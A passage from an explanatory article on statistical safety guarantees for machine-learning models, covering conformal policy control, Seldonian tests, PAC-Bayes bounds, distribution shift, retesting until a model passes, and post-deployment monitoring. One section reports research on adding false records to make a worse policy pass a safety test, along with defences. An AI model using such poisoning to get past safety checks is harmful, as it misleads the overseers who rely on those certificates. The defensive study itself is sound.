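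In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) found that the excess scales as √(log m / n) for m settings and n records, so the number of settings matters much less than the amount of data. In their experiments on synthetic data for multilabel classification and real data for object detection, methods that allowed for sampling error controlled the risk more steadily than methods that forced the loss to be monotone.

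### Using a trusted policy to regulate a new one

*Conformal Policy Control* applies an average guarantee to decision policies. The user has an old policy with an acceptable level of harm, records of its decisions, and a new policy that performs better but may be dangerous. The method doesn't accept or reject the new policy. It limits how much more often each action may occur than under the old one:

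π_limited(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β π_old(a | x) ).

Here x is the information the policy is given about the case, a is an action, and β is the cap. After capping, the method rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the old policy gives a high dose to 10% of patients and the new one gives it to 70%. The high dose harms 20% of those who get it, and the low dose harms 4%.

| Cap β | Patients on the high dose | Patients harmed |
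|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the old policy) | 10% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 10.4% |
| 7 (the new policy) | 70% | 15.2% |

A hospital that tolerates harm to 8% of patients should use β = 1, but it doesn't know the values in the last column. The method estimates them from the old records with importance weights and assumes the worst about the next case, as conformal risk control does. It starts with the smallest cap and raises the cap until the estimated harm exceeds the tolerance.

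To use the limited policy, the computer draws an action from one of the two original policies, accepts it with a suitable probability and otherwise draws again. A language model, for example, would generate an answer and sometimes discard it and generate another. This takes extra computing time for each decision but no retraining, and users can change their tolerance later.

The guarantee is that the average harm is at most τ plus an extra term, like the one for unstable losses. This term is a multiple of how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The exact importance weights also take too much computation, so the software approximates them. Its guarantee is therefore only approximate in practice, like that of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

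The main experiments covered three tasks:

- **Medical questions.** A filter removed doubtful claims from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. This experiment tested the paper's extension of conformal risk control, without a second policy. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, and often more, partly because Learn then Test offers the stricter high-probability guarantee.
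- **Choosing training data.** A learner picked new records from three data sets while trying to avoid forbidden ones. The method kept violations at its 20% target, and in some cases the learner predicted better than it did without any limit.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

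These tolerances suit a laboratory that wants to avoid wasted tests. They are much looser than a hospital's limit on patient harm, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work at 1% or 0.1%. At such limits, the allowance for the next case would by itself require many records.

### Can a Seldonian algorithm regulate someone else's model?

According to *Conformal Policy Control*, the greatest difference between the two approaches is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a model that a third party has trained. This is true of a complete Seldonian algorithm, which trains its own candidate. But its safety test can be used on its own to check a model trained by someone else, as the bought tumour model shows. The test can only accept or reject the model, and a model trained without the limit in mind will often fail.

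In the résumé example, suppose a company sells the employer the least-squares line ŷ = 2x/3. Its gap is 0.67, which exceeds the employer's limit of 0.1. If the employer tested the line on 10,000 applicants, they would reject it practically every time and have nothing to use instead.

The result changes if the employer may adjust the line. Multiplying its predictions by a factor λ gives a slope of 2λ/3 and a gap of 4λ/3 − 2, which is zero at λ = 1.5. If the employer runs Learn then Test on the ten factors 1.0, 1.1, …, 1.9, using t-tests at a level of 0.005, the factor 1.5 passes about 98% of the time. QNDLR, which trains its own line, returned a line in 61% of runs with the same number of applicants. The comparison favors Learn then Test, because the company trained the model on its own data and one of the ten factors happens to remove the gap exactly. Still, an employer that buys a model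 can use all 10,000 records for testing.

The adjustment has to be one that can reduce the gap. If the employer could only add the same constant to every prediction, both groups' mean errors would change equally, so the gap would stay at 0.67 and no setting would be safe. For a neural network with a complicated fault, nobody may know which adjustment would help. This is the best argument for certifying within training, where candidate selection can change all of a model's adjustable numbers at once and searches for a model that is both accurate and likely to pass.

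The criticism also leaves out the 2015 work on policy improvement, which covered mixtures of an old policy and a new one. The algorithm can mix in a new policy that it did not train. In the dosing example, a mixture with 25% of the new policy gives the high dose to 25% of patients, as does a cap of β = 1. The two methods differ when there are many possible actions, because a cap mainly restricts actions that are much more likely under the new policy than under the old one, while a mixture reduces every change by the same proportion.

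A practical advantage of certifying a model after training is that a hospital or regulator can do it with its own records, without seeing the training data or trusting the developer's account of how the model was trained. But it must make sure that the developer never had those records. A developer who wants to sell the model still has good reason to train it with a constraint, so that it passes such tests.

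### Bounds from the training data

Every method so far sets some records aside. PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine Valiant's kind of guarantee with a Bayesian-style prior, can use the training records themselves. Before seeing the data, the user chooses a probability distribution P over models. Training then produces another distribution Q, and each prediction comes from a model drawn at random from Q. For harms between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

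R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

R(Q) is the average true harm of models drawn from Q, R̂(Q) is their average harm on the n training records, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P. The bound loosens as this distance grows, which accounts for the search among models. If P gives equal weight to each model in a finite set Θ and Q picks one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln|Θ|, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

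With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.02 if Q equals P and 0.16 if KL is 500. If each weight in a million-weight network contributes 0.02 on average, KL is 20,000 and the margin is 1, which makes the bound useless. Researchers can reduce KL by choosing P with part of the data, but this again requires setting records aside. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to predictions from randomly drawn models, so a hospital that wants one fixed model needs a further argument.

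### Mathematical proof

Formal verification doesn't need a sample, because it proves that a program has a property for every input in a stated range. In the insulin formula from earlier, with a target of 108, CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, the dose rises with both blood sugar and carbohydrates. The highest dose for blood sugar up to 400 mg/dL and meals of up to 150 grams of carbohydrates is therefore 29.2 + 17.6, or about 47 units. This proves, with no probability of failure, that the formula never recommends more than 50 units in this range. Similar proofs are possible for neural networks, but they become much harder as the networks grow.

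The proof doesn't show that 47 units are safe for a particular patient, which would require a mathematical model of the patient's body. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an ambitious version of this approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof may also bound the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require certainty about what will happen.

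Andrew Dickson published a critique the same year, arguing that biology and other sciences have nothing like the complete set of rules that a proof would need, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and err on the side of caution. That is a good reply when engineers understand a machine's physics well, but it is much weaker for an AI system that talks to people, because no one has a validated model of how people will respond.

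AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, which makes verification easier but doesn't make the world model more accurate. Other recent work, such as the filter for AI agents described earlier, estimates the necessary model from data, so its certificates again depend on a sample.

### Choosing an approach

| Approach | What it needs | What it promises | When to prefer it |
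|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian training | Control over training, and enough data to train and test | With probability 1 − δ, no model above the limit | Ordinary training would rarely give an acceptable model |
| Safety test alone | A fixed model and fresh records | The same, for that model | The model is probably acceptable already |
| Learn then Test | A model, a list of settings and fresh records | With probability 1 − δ, every setting kept is within the limit | A simple adjustment could fix the model, or several risks matter |
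| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Fresh records, and a risk that falls as the sets grow | With probability 1 − δ, a risk within the limit | Someone can act on a set of possible answers |
| Conformal risk control | Fresh records, and usually a loss that falls with caution | A risk within the limit on average over data sets | The user recalibrates often |
| Conformal policy control | An acceptable old policy, its records, and both policies' action probabilities | Average harm near the limit, depending on stability | A new policy is useful but too risky to adopt in full |
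| PAC-Bayes | A distribution over models chosen in advance | With probability 1 − δ, a bound for randomly drawn models | Records are too scarce to set any aside |
| Formal verification | The program and, for real-world harms, a model of its surroundings | The property holds for every input covered, if the model is right | The limit concerns the output itself, or engineers understand the surroundings well |

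## How a valid guarantee fails in use

Suppose a company sells a hospital a tumour model with a certificate. The model passed a safety test for a miss rate of at most 5%, with δ = 0.05, and the company calculated everything correctly. The certificate can still mislead the hospital, because its proof assumes that the test records are accurate, that they resemble the hospital's own patients, and that nobody used them to choose the model. Researchers knew about some of these gaps by late 2019, when Thomas listed students working on changed populations, changing conditions and corrupted data.

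### A different mix of patients

The company's model misses 1% of malignant tumours in group A and 10% in group B. In the company's records, 90% of malignant tumours came from group A, so the overall miss rate was

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

At the hospital, half of them come from group B:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

The same model now breaks the limit, as it would at any hospital where group B accounts for more than about 44% of malignant tumours.

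The overall figure of 1.9% does not show this, so the hospital should ask for the results by group and weight them by its own mix of groups. The result for a small group may be uncertain. If the company tested 1,000 malignant tumours, only 100 came from group B, and ten misses among those 100 give an exact upper bound of about 16% for that group.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, built this correction into training. Their method, Shifty, needs no records from the new population. The user names the attribute whose mix may change and gives either the new share of each group or a range for it. If the shares are known, the algorithm reweights the test records to match them, as in importance sampling. If only ranges are known, it computes the upper bound for the worst mix within them and returns the model only if that bound meets the limit.

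This protection requires more data. For the tumour model, reweighting to a 50/50 mix makes the results so much more variable that keeping the same margin takes about 13 times as many records. A guarantee over a wide range of mixes is also hard to satisfy. If group B's share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the worst mix has a miss rate of 4.6%, which leaves only 0.4 percentage points for the margin.

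Giguere and colleagues used university entrance exam data to test a version of Shifty based on the t-test. Its models stayed fair when the mix of students changed, while those from existing methods did not. However, Shifty assumes that the people within each group stay the same. The test only changed the mix in one set of records, so it can't show whether the models would stay fair if the people within each group changed too.

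A hospital that can't predict its mix of groups could require a miss rate of at most 5% in each group. Any mix would then meet the limit. The company's model would fail this test because of group B.

### Changes that reweighting can and cannot fix

Sometimes the cases change in ways that no group label captures, as when the hospital sees smaller tumours than the company did. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard correction, which applies importance weights to the old records. These weights are usually impossible to calculate exactly for complex data such as images.

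Reweighting by the measurements also assumes that a tumour with given measurements is as likely to be malignant as before. Suppose the hospital's scanner makes malignant tumours look the way benign ones looked on the company's scanner. The hospital then can't work out the new miss rate by reweighting old records, and it needs new records with reliable diagnoses.

A given change affects some harms more than others. If malignant tumours become rarer but look the same, the miss rate doesn't change, because it counts only malignant tumours. But if the hospital has limited the share of operations performed on healthy people, the same change can push that share over the limit. When a model flags 98% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones, 66% of the resulting operations are on healthy people if 5% of tumours are malignant, and 91% if only 1% are.

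### How much a guarantee weakens with distance

If nobody knows what has changed, a general bound can limit the damage. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new populations give to any event. For a harm between 0 and 1,

new risk ≤ old risk + TV.

In the tumour example, the share of group B rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so TV is 0.4 and the bound allows a miss rate of up to 41.9%, while the true rate is 5.5%. The bound is so loose because it must hold even for a model that fails on every case that has become more common. Someone who knows the two groups' miss rates, which differ by 9 percentage points, can calculate the actual increase as 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 percentage points.

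*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for fairness between groups. A simple version follows from the formula above. If a classifier's rates of positive predictions for women and men differ by at most 0.15, and each group's distribution moves by at most 0.05, the gap can grow to 0.25. A user who needs a gap of at most 0.15 after the change therefore has to certify a gap of at most 0.05 before it.

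These bounds help most when someone controls the change. *Conformal Policy Control* cites a similar result for decision policies, in which a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the difference between them. A developer can calculate that difference because both policies' action probabilities are known, but a hospital can't calculate how next year's patients will differ from last year's. Even a small difference can matter, since a miss rate certified at 3% is sure to stay within 5% only if TV is at most 0.02.

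### Conditions that drift

A model that is gradually getting worse can pass a safety test even when the records clearly show the decline. Suppose a model's miss rate over five years is 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, with 1,000 malignant tumours each year. The average is 4% and its upper bound is about 4.5%, so the model meets a 5% limit. But its miss rate is already 6%, and it will reach 7% next year if the trend continues.

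*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the average with a forecast. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate how a new policy would have performed in each past period, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, SPIN creates many alternative histories by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors, and repeats the forecast for each. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's future performance is above the upper bound for the existing policy.

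SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The target failure rate was 5%, and the table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the existing one.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
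| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored drift failed most often when the drift was slow. Fast drift makes past results vary widely, which widens the confidence bounds, so the algorithm usually keeps the existing policy. When drift is slow, the bounds stay narrow even though the estimate is wrong. Slow change is therefore not a good reason to ignore drift.

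SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded its target at the higher speeds of drift, because its intervals are exact only with unlimited data. When there was no drift, SPIN improved less on the existing policy than the ordinary test did. In a diabetes simulation with changing insulin sensitivity, its failure rate stayed near 5%, even though the changes there may not follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes.

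A forecast can't account for a sudden change in performance. Chandak and colleagues assume that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift. A new scanner can violate the first assumption by changing performance abruptly, and a lending model that changes who applies for loans violates the second.

Forecasts are also less precise than averages. In the five-year example, fitting a straight line and extending it by one year gives a margin about 2.3 times as wide as the average's.

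### Testing again until a model passes

After No Solution Found, it is tempting to change the model and run the safety test again on the same records. Suppose a team does this ten times with δ = 0.05, and all ten models are unsafe. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Tests on the same records are usually not independent, and in the worst case the probability is 10 × 0.05, or 50%.

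The 50% limit for ten tests holds only if the team learns nothing from each test except that the model failed. In that case, the sequence of models it would try is fixed in advance, and each has at most a 5% chance of passing wrongly. But if an engineer looks at which tumours the model missed and adjusts the model until it recognises them, the model has been fitted to the test records. After just one such adjustment, it may be almost certain to pass even if it is no better on other patients.

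The certificate looks the same whether the model passed on the first attempt or the tenth, so a buyer should ask for a dated log of every test. Without one, the buyer should treat the certificate as unproven and test the model on records the company has never had.

A team can keep a valid guarantee in several ways:

- **Fresh data.** The team can use the old test records for development and test one final model on new ones. Fresh records alone don't solve the problem if the team keeps collecting them until a model passes, because ten independent tests at δ = 0.05 again give a 40% chance of a false pass.
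- **A divided δ.** With ten planned attempts, each gets 0.005, as with the ten thresholds in Learn then Test. If the number of attempts is open, attempt k can get 6δ/(π²k²), which never adds up to more than δ. The tenth attempt gets about 0.0003, and with Hoeffding's inequality it needs about 2.7 times as much data as a single test at 0.05. Dividing δ works on reused records only if the team sees nothing but the verdicts.
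- **Tests designed for repeated use.** The betting test described earlier lets a team check one model after every tumour. For ten models chosen in advance, each must reach 200 units of money instead of 20. A model that misses 2% would typically need about 470 malignant tumours instead of 270.

Chandak and colleagues agree that each test should ideally use new data, but SPIN reuses old test records because this gives narrower intervals. They argue that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift, and SPIN's failure rates support this. But because SPIN adds new records before each test, a team that retests on the same records without adding new ones can't rely on that result.

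### False records

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied how many false records it takes to defeat the safety test for a new decision policy. They started with 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the old one, then added false records designed to do as much damage as possible. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 false records were enough to make the worse policy pass almost every time in a simple navigation game and a diabetes simulation. With a common variant that rescales the weights, one false record was enough.

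This was a worst-case test, and most errors in real data would do less harm. But false records can occur without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas give the examples of software misreading doctors' handwritten notes in intensive care, and of an insulin pump with the wrong settings, which could produce 49 false records in a morning.

Their defence, Panacea, caps the importance weights so that no record can count for too much. The user states the most false records the data might contain and how much distortion they can tolerate, and the algorithm calculates the cap. At a strict setting, the bad policy never passed the test with ordinary importance sampling, even with about 150 false records. With the variant, the number of false records needed for it to pass in the diabetes simulation rose from one to 65. At the loosest setting, one false record was still enough.

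These results are a best case, because Ozisik and Thomas gave Panacea the true number of false records. A hospital would have to guess that number. If the guess is too low, the hospital loses the guarantee, and if it is too high, the cap becomes so strict that the algorithm will often reject good policies.

Ordinary safety tests are less fragile because they count every record equally. If up to ten of the 1,000 test tumours might be missed cancers wrongly recorded as recognised, the hospital can guard against this by accepting at most 28 recorded misses instead of 38. It could justify the number ten by comparing a random sample of records with the original files. If it checks 299 and finds no error, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. This works only if the original files are right, and a cancer that no doctor diagnosed will be missing from them too.

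For a test with importance weights, a reviewer can also remove the few records with the largest weights and compute the bound again. If the verdict changes, somebody should check each removed record by hand.

### Monitoring the model in use

Once the hospital uses the model, it can count actual misses. If it runs an ordinary statistical test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a model exactly at the limit would have about a 95% chance of triggering at least one in five years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) instead recommends statistical methods that remain valid however often the user checks the results and whenever the user decides to stop.

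For this purpose, the hospital can reverse the betting test and bet that the miss rate is above 5%. Each missed tumour then multiplies its money by 1.95, and each recognised one by 0.95. If the alarm is set to go off when the money reaches 20 units, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, even over decades.

If the miss rate is 10%, the alarm typically comes after about 150 malignant tumours. If it is 5.5%, as with the 50/50 mix, even the best choice of bets takes nearly 12,000 tumours. Monitoring is therefore good at catching large failures but may never catch small ones. The hospital can find those more easily by comparing its mix of patients with the company's.

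*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops a method of this kind for any harm measured on a bounded scale. The method tracks the evidence separately for each possible setting of a model, so a hospital could see which thresholds are still acceptable. It makes no assumption about how the population will change. The paper's experiments used real data sets, including some that had changed naturally over time.

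Other methods monitor the running risk, which is the average harm since the model came into use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) suggests that users consider taking a model offline and retraining it if its running risk rises above its risk in the original population. This threshold is stricter than the certificate's, because a model whose miss rate rises from 1.9% to 3% is still within the certificate's 5% limit.

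A running average can also react slowly. Suppose a model misses 2% of the first 10,000 malignant tumours and 10% of those that follow. The average reaches 5% only after another 6,000 tumours, and the model has missed 600 more cancers by then. A betting monitor also reacts slowly after a long period of success, because the hospital loses most of its betting money while the model works well. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses tests that restart to monitor models that predict loan defaults. These tests respond faster, but the designer has to account for the false alarms that restarting can add.

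All of these monitors need to know what happened after the model made its prediction. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hospital may never re-examine a tumour that the model has called benign. If 1% of tumours are malignant and the model misses 5% of those, a hospital that re-examines a random sample of tumours labelled benign would have to check about 2,000 to find one missed cancer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents one of a family of methods that need fewer true outcomes because they combine them with many predicted ones.

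An easier method is to watch the inputs, such as patients' ages or the share from each group. This gives an early warning, but many changes are harmless. With an 80/20 mix, for example, the tumour model's miss rate is 2.8%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* argues that harmless changes shouldn't trigger costly interventions, and notes that nobody had yet used these sequential methods to judge whether the evidence for a system is still sufficient.

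An alarm that comes only after many failures is too late for machines that act in the world. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for individual runs. The system learns from a person who watches the robot and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe, and it later raises an alarm when the robot approaches a similar situation. On average, it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs, even if it has learned from only a few examples. Unlike the betting monitor, which limits false alarms, this system limits missed ones. Its guarantee still depends on future failures resembling those the person saw.

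### When to withdraw a certificate

The hospital should withdraw the certificate as soon as the model, its threshold or its data preparation changes, because the safety test covered a different system. This also applies when the model changes by learning from the cases it sees. The hospital should also withdraw the certificate if the mix of patients falls outside the range the test covered, or if a monitor shows the harm is above the limit.

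A certificate should have an expiry date and lapse unless the model passes a new test on recent records. The absence of an alarm is not enough to keep it, because an alarm requires evidence that the model is unsafe, whereas the company had to show that the model was safe before issuing the certificate. With few outcomes, the hospital can show neither, so without an expiry date a model could stay in use for years with no current evidence that it is safe. Each renewal gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, so the hospital should divide δ among the renewals it plans.

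Somebody also has to decide in advance what replaces the model after an alarm. If doctors have stopped reading scans themselves, the hospital may keep using the model because it has no alternative.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

- What harm does the guarantee limit, and is the limit an average that could hide a badly treated subgroup?
- Who or what decided whether each test case was harmful? If it was another model, who checked that model?
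- Where and when did the test records come from, and what were the results for each group?
- Which changes in the population does the guarantee allow for, and how large can they be?
- How many models did the team test on these records, and what did it see after each failure?
- How often does the algorithm return no model? If it usually does, the share of returned models that are unsafe can be far above δ.
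- Is the statistical bound valid for any data, or does it rely on an approximation?
- How many false records would it take to reverse the verdict, and who checked the records?
- How will the user learn the true outcomes, and how many cases would it take to notice that the harm had doubled?
- When does the certificate expire, who can withdraw it sooner, and what will the user do without the model?
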